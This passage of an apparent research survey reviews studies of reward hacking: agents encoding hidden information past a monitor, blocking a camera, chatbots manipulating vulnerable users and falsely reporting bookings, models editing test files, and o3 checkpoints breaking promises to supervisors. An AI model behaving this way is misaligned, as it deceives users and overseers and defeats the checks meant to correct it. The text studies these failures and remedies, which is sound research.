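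The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and nothing else, its summary described the same finances more doubtfully. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but did not affect the MONA agent's, which stayed at about 0.4. These results come from five runs.

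In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor probably did not cause the hiding.

Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents given ordinary training did not settle on collusion either.

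### Blocking the camera

The third main experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both.

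The researchers computed the best policy for different horizons, the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, and added varying amounts of noise. The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but did with longer horizons. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without hacking.

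They also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from data Google DeepMind released, rather than from a new full-scale run. Ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while PPO with MONA hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast.

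Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA gets such results merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started PPO from a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained the behaviour away, which is good evidence that the incentive itself had changed. However, the approval was unusually good because it came from a policy that could already do the task perfectly.

### What the approval may depend on

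MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a reward based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made when given each summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries and exploited the frozen copy's response to that tone.

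Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer approves an action if it would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what follows.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and approves the action according to the result.
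5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The prediction market shows how approval can go wrong even without an observed outcome. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

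Heath tried learned approval in *Camera Dropbox*. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the difference between the two served as the approval. In the best reported run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little chance to hack, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

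### The cost in performance and the single-step limit

MONA usually earns less observed reward than ordinary training because it does not maximise total reward. When the reward is accurate, the lower reward means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake. An overseer who could not see the point of the move would not have approved it, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

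The loss depends on the overseer. If the approval is the value function of an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it is the value function of a human expert, MONA can improve on imitation: the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. In 2025 the researchers nevertheless considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey of reward hacking includes MONA among the remedies for deception by language-model agents.

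The theorem also does not rule out multi-step hacks. An agent may take the preparatory step because that step happens to earn a high reward by itself, and then exploit the opportunity. Uesato and colleagues' approval agents did something similar when gathering apples brought them next to a register. A model may also hack for reasons that did not come from its reinforcement learning.

MONA still fully rewards tampering within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised the inputs in its tests and returned the expected outputs. This takes no preparation, and MONA would reinforce it as strongly as ordinary training would. The same applies to a response that flatters its rater.

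Developers partly choose what counts as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If a model writes its rubric and its response in one output and receives one reward for both, the whole rollout is a single step and MONA changes nothing. An agent that can run programs can also overwrite a test file and submit its work for scoring in a single step, by putting both actions in one script.

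## When the reward depends on people's judgements and preferences, 2020–2026

Decoupled approval and MONA are meant to keep an overseer's feedback reliable. In many products, however, the reward comes from users' clicks, ratings or comparisons of answers, so users' tastes, moods and beliefs are part of the reward context. The system's ordinary work includes choosing what to show and tell users, which affects their tastes, moods and beliefs, so a designer cannot simply stop the system from influencing them.

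### Changing the users instead of serving them

A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can gain by changing what its users want, like the system that chose posts in *Agent Incentives*. It can also gain by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be welcome and intended, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent crashes changes its own data by preventing crashes.

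Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Training on immediate reward often hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later. The researchers wrote two small "unit tests" to check whether a learning algorithm keeps such incentives hidden.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero at each step. Its loss is the squared error, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number lowers the average to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now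 so that later predictions are easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. The designers want an agent that considers only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

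Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods on immediate reward almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, although the loss and rewards were unchanged.

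They failed because this outer loop compares learners whose circumstances depend on their own past behaviour. An agent that has been cooperating earns 0 at the step when the outer loop measures it, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though every gradient update pushes it towards defecting. Cooperation won out even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because policies change slowly, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier and is now receiving the benefit. The same correlation can lead Q-learning agents to cooperate without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

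A company could create an outer loop unintentionally. If it trained several chatbots on immediate ratings and kept the one with the most loyal users after a month, it would be selecting for long-term influence on users, even though no single update had rewarded that influence. MONA restricts what each reward can reinforce during training, so its theorem would not cover this selection.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This "context swapping" brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic and affected how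 often that type of user came back. In this simulation, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, it changed users more for the same accuracy. The researchers built these changes in users into the simulation, so the results are evidence that the choice of training algorithm can increase such changes, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

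### Whose preferences count when preferences change

People's preferences also change without any recommender, and some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person should judge the system. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ to the state of the world s. The cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both:

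$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any action, including one the system takes while the person is in a different state. An uninfluenceable learning process requires some fact about the world that determines which reward function is right, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a fact always exists.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised at the next step, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. She rates these actions differently when she is tired than when she is energised.

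| Who judges | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

The trainer could judge every action by Diana's initial preferences, by her preferences at the time of each action, or by those she ends up with. Over H steps, these three objectives are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

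If Diana starts out tired, the totals for never nudging and always nudging are as follows.

| Preferences used | Never, 2 steps | Always, 2 steps | Never, 3 steps | Always, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Initial preferences always favour leaving Diana alone, and final preferences always favour nudging her. Current preferences favour leaving her alone when there are two steps and nudging her when there are three. With three steps, her approval of the two later nudges, once she is energised, outweighs her objection to the first, when she is tired.

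Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana's case and for a recommender that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects to this beforehand and approves of it afterwards. It may seem reasonable to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, but no general formula based only on the numbers can make that distinction, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

Even if the ratings are correct, arguing that influencing Bob is best because his later approval outweighs his initial objection assumes that different versions of Bob rate on the same scale. Weighing their ratings against each other also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob could raise his objection enough to prevent the influence, the influenced Bob could raise his approval in response, and so on.

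Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods make this choice implicitly. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximises current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Collecting people's comparisons of finished chatbot responses is closer to using final preferences, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Learning a reward model once and using it for long conversations resembles using initial preferences.

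Using initial preferences does not prevent harmful influence either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would be rewarded for keeping him one, and for steering him back if he changes his mind. Such a system may even move a person away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him working as one, however unhappy he becomes.

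Another objective uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Under this objective, the assistant still turns Derek into a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without it. If a system must maximise current preferences without changing how they develop, often its only option is to do nothing. Designers can instead treat one set of preferences as authoritative, but then they have to know which set should be.

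Considering only the next step is not reliably safe. Clickbait can earn a click now but make users distrust the recommender later, so a system that considers only the next step may choose it when one that plans further ahead would not. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence users, but it also makes the system ignore the harmful later effects of other kinds of influence.

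Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as inaction. For both Diana and Bob, inaction is the only policy that passes this test. If more than one policy passes, the proposal selects one that no alternative could improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another.

They conclude that each of the eight objectives they compare either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no general definition of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Small examples can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but they can't show how often it would fail in practice. The problems arise even though the examples assume full knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not solve them.

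### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot would learn to influence its raters. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users simulated by language models, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

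Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, but the chatbot did not always influence the reward context. In simulated therapy, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking heroin again, rated encouragement more highly, and in political conversations, users preferred agreement. In both, the chatbot could earn a higher rating by exploiting a bias the user already had.

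In a third setting, users were undecided about a harmful action, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to act and so improved its later ratings. In the fourth setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets or restaurant tables with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking.

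Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded appropriate advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user that included clues to their character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

To illustrate this, the researchers gave the trained chatbot the same message from a chef twice, with different notes about him. The chef had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

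Reward maximisation would be expected to produce this behaviour. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would lower its reward from 98% of users and raise it from only 2%. Because its response can depend on the notes, it can encourage harm only with the 2% and avoid losing reward from the rest. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the chatbot could also tell users apart by arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the first message, or the user's second message, although it sometimes had more trouble doing so. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

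The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did, however, improve the model's scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original model, so a developer relying on the tests would have missed the problem.

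The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began talking users out of booking. One user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring at a film festival. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

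All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that models can learn through training to find and target such users if they exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 user study by Wen and co-workers, which found similar effects with real people when models were trained on annotators' feedback in lower-stakes settings.

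### Raters who see only part of what happened

The chatbot's lies about bookings earned good ratings because the users could not see the tool's error message. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a policy gains by making raters overestimate it, as their assistant did by keeping errors out of a log. They use "overjustification" for cases where a policy sacrifices true value to avoid being underrated. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

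A developer might try to correct for what the rater cannot see. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater sees two sets of observations, o and o′, and estimates the value G of whatever produced each. The probability that they prefer o is

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o'])\big)$$

Here B is the rater's belief about what happened, β is how consistently they choose the better option, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. Standard training assumes that people compare the true values. A developer who knew B could instead look for values of G that explain the rater's choices given B.

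Sometimes a rater's choices are consistent with several ways of valuing the outcomes. In the software-installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant redirected its errors. Suppose the rater thinks both are equally likely and values the log at 5. Each outcome could be worth 5, or normal logging could be worth 0 and redirected errors 10. More comparisons of the same kind cannot determine which is right, and a policy trained on the second set of values gets more reward for redirecting its errors.

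Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases, with a rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three cases. In one of the three, the rater's choices did not determine the values, so the researchers attribute the success to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the choices do determine the values, a small error in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Obtaining such a model is harder. People do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system, so the researchers suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them. They also note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would not be misled on average, because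 they would already know how often it hides errors, though real raters don't have this knowledge.

### A model that supplies its own preference data

Even a rater who sees everything says only which of two responses is better, not why. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often collect these comparisons on the model's own outputs and use them to train a reward model r. For each prompt x, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, they minimise

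$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This raises the reward of y_w relative to y_l but does not identify which features of y_w made it better. If a model's better responses also tend to promote a particular brand, the reward model may learn to favour the brand. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study how a model can influence its later training in this way.

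Hahm and colleagues built the influence into their experiments. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so that its good responses often contained the word "AI" and its poor ones did not, mainly when the prompt included the phrase "can you". The model did not discover that it could shape its preference data, and it had not been rewarded for doing so. The researchers leave open whether such a link between quality and wording would arise in normal training. They distinguish their case from reward tampering because the model does not change the reward function to get more reward.

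They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. But when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, whereas the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

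Further training raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, both with PPO and with direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. Selecting responses this way also amplified nine other built-in biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a tendency towards self-preservation.

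Corrupted preference data explains only part of this bias. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four independent reward models that preferred otherwise similar text without "AI". The word still became more common, because the model's better responses contained it. Selecting for quality therefore increased the bias even though the reward context was sound.

To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers used the tampered comparisons to train reward models for two other language models, in whose outputs the word "AI" had no link to quality. When response quality peaked during training, the share of responses containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The comparison with the original model is rough, but it suggests that the link built into that model's outputs accounts for much of the rise to 100%.

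Selecting among 16 responses increased the bias only when bias was linked to quality. It raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2% when biased responses were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but did not increase it when the two were about equally good.

Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of responses containing "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. Averaging several reward models produced a win rate above 90%, but the share of responses containing "AI" reached 100%. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the trained model eventually helped. Once nearly every response contained the word, most new pairs had it in both responses, so comparing them did not train the reward model to favour it. By the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly, but the quality of the responses also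 improved much more slowly.

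## Whether training on reward produces a policy that pursues reward, 2022–2026

A causal influence diagram is used to predict what an optimal policy would do, which is to take whichever path yields the most reward. A trained network may not do this. Hahm and colleagues' model, for example, shaped its own preference data without aiming to. Incentive analysis is therefore reliable for a trained policy only if training makes the policy pursue reward, or at least act as though it did. In 2022, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether training does this.

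### An agent that tests what its reward measures

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward instead, and no observation can prove it wrong.

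Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

- The distal hypothesis: reward equals the number on the box.
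- The proximal hypothesis: reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering. A better measure of what people want wouldn't help, because the box is already a perfect measure and any reward still has to reach the agent through some physical process.

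The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step and the agent gives the hypothesis probability p. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can use a sheet of paper marked 1 to get a reward of 1 on every remaining step. If it is false, the agent gets nothing for one step and goes back to work. With H steps left, the test gains 0.5H with probability p and loses 0.5 with probability 1 − p, compared with honest work, so it raises expected reward whenever p exceeds 1/(H + 1). This threshold is about 0.1% with 1,000 steps left and about 17% with five. The calculation ignores the risk that somebody notices the test and switches the agent off.

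The full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
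6. An advanced enough agent will beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen gives cases where an assumption of the argument fails. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is so much simpler than any hypothesis about computers and people on Earth that the program would never run an experiment to tell them apart. An agent that values only its next few rewards would not experiment either, because it would lose too much of that reward. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and so avoids the unfamiliar plans that the argument predicts.

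One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But the agent has to receive this message somehow, for instance through a button press. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward equals what the camera sees, unless somebody pressed the button", which still fits all the evidence. Cohen thinks such measures might make the hypothesis complicated enough for an agent to ignore, but leaves this for others to investigate.

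### Reward as reinforcement

In a 2022 essay on policy-gradient training, Alex Turner argued that trained policies do not, in general, optimise reward. Its main example is a robot that people reward by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up.

If the robot later works out what the button does, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to seek reinforcement. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of dealing with rubbish. Omohundro used similar reasoning to argue that an agent would protect its utility function.

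Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so selection alone doesn't show that a policy will pursue reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red objects. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet most people don't pursue it as such. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward behaviour don't show that real policies will pursue reward either, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Training can't reinforce reward tampering that a policy never tries.

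Under this argument, a policy can still learn tampering by accident. If the robot bumps into the button early on, the resulting reward makes another press more likely, so Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the consequences. The argument also does not cover agents like AIXI, which Turner agrees would seize control of their reward because they explicitly plan to maximise it. People disagree about how many practical algorithms resemble AIXI in this respect. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

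### Exploration, generalisation and knowledge of the grader

Cohen's agent holds up the paper because it predicts a benefit, even if it has never done anything similar. Turner's robot has no such motive unless past reward happened to produce one. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds that habits are not enough for an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a policy could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

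Cohen points out that evolution is slow and can test a trait only on real lives. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could try out policies in imagined situations and discard those that miss an opportunity for reward.

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Cohen would describe Turner's robot as a reward maximiser with an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis, and accepts that this amounts to saying it just wants to put rubbish away. The remaining disagreement is over whether training produces such a bias in agents that have to act in the wider world.

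Language models usually don't observe their reward, because the training software computes it after the rollout, so they can't change an input and see how the reward responds. But they have learned about rewards and graders from pretraining text before reinforcement learning begins. For this reason, Turner in 2025 withdrew an earlier argument that a policy would learn about reward too late for reward-directed thoughts to become its main motive. A pretrained model can have such thoughts from the first update. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

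### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by training a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that change its beliefs about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The documents instead present the preference as established fact, and they never show a model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to imitate.

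Teaching a model only the grader's preference would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, might infer that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using them. The documents in the main experiments therefore always described a conflict between two of these four: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation.

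Let f be a coding habit, such as using comprehensions, and ¬f its opposite, such as writing out loops. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers f and another party D prefers ¬f, while a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's solutions that show f, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is zero if a model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight, so it measures the grader's influence relative to the other party's. To average over several habits, the researchers use differences in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a habit that is almost universal has little room to increase.

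The researchers tested the measure on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned that way more strongly, so the researchers attribute this to incomplete training.

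### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to documents about authority does not alone explain the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

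For the honesty tests, some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, while others described the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
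|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and used the tool. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

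Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for an independent check. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to edit the unit-test files that determined their reward. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the mean gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had also formed the impression that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, both models seem to have learned something more general from hacking than how to edit tests.

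The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. Differences in how convincing the documents were could distort the size of a single gap, but they don't easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints trained on the same documents. A small gap in another model might only mean that the model had not adopted the new beliefs, since the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results.

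Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

### Learning what the grader will accept

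Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how such knowledge grew over a whole training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, with GRPO on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests the model's code passed in a deliberately flawed test program. The model could pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, by making the program exit early, or by using a configuration file that the testing software loads. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the code worked.

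At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions. They asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the flawed tests, and why it would pass if it was wrong. Two other language models scored the answers. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting test results at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% at step 164 and later levelled off near 65%.

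The scores also helped predict later hacking while the current rate was still low. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high combined scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

The model may have first used an exploit before understanding it. In Beigi and colleagues' example, the model submits the always-equal object at step 40 and thinks it is a correct solution. By step 140, it states that the object doesn't solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. This order is consistent with Turner's account, in which reward strengthens a behaviour whether or not the policy understands why it works. Understanding the exploit may then have helped the behaviour spread.

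It also seems to have helped the model adapt. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model moved to the remaining one. Its ability to explain that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began exploiting it more often. In another branch, they switched to an accurate reward when the model was hacking 40% of the time. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, while the combined score barely changed. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

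The model thus kept its knowledge of the loopholes when it had no use for them, which is a capability and not evidence of a wish for reward. This knowledge does contribute to hacking. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test program in view fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the removal made partly correct solutions rarer and ordinary failures more common, and Beigi and colleagues do not consider it a clean remedy.

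### Following a grader and altering it

The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy's choices depend on what its grader rewards. They are much weaker evidence on whether the policy would alter the grading. In these tests, the model met the grader's preferences through its work, by changing its quotation marks or by finishing a task in a way it had promised not to. No test measured whether it would rewrite the grader's criteria or falsify what the grader saw to score higher.

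The results from Redwood's models link tampering and reward-seeking more closely. These models had learned to edit their tests, and they then showed larger grader gaps, which indicate more reward-seeking. Nobody has yet tested whether models that seek reward more are also more likely to tamper. A shorter account of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other.

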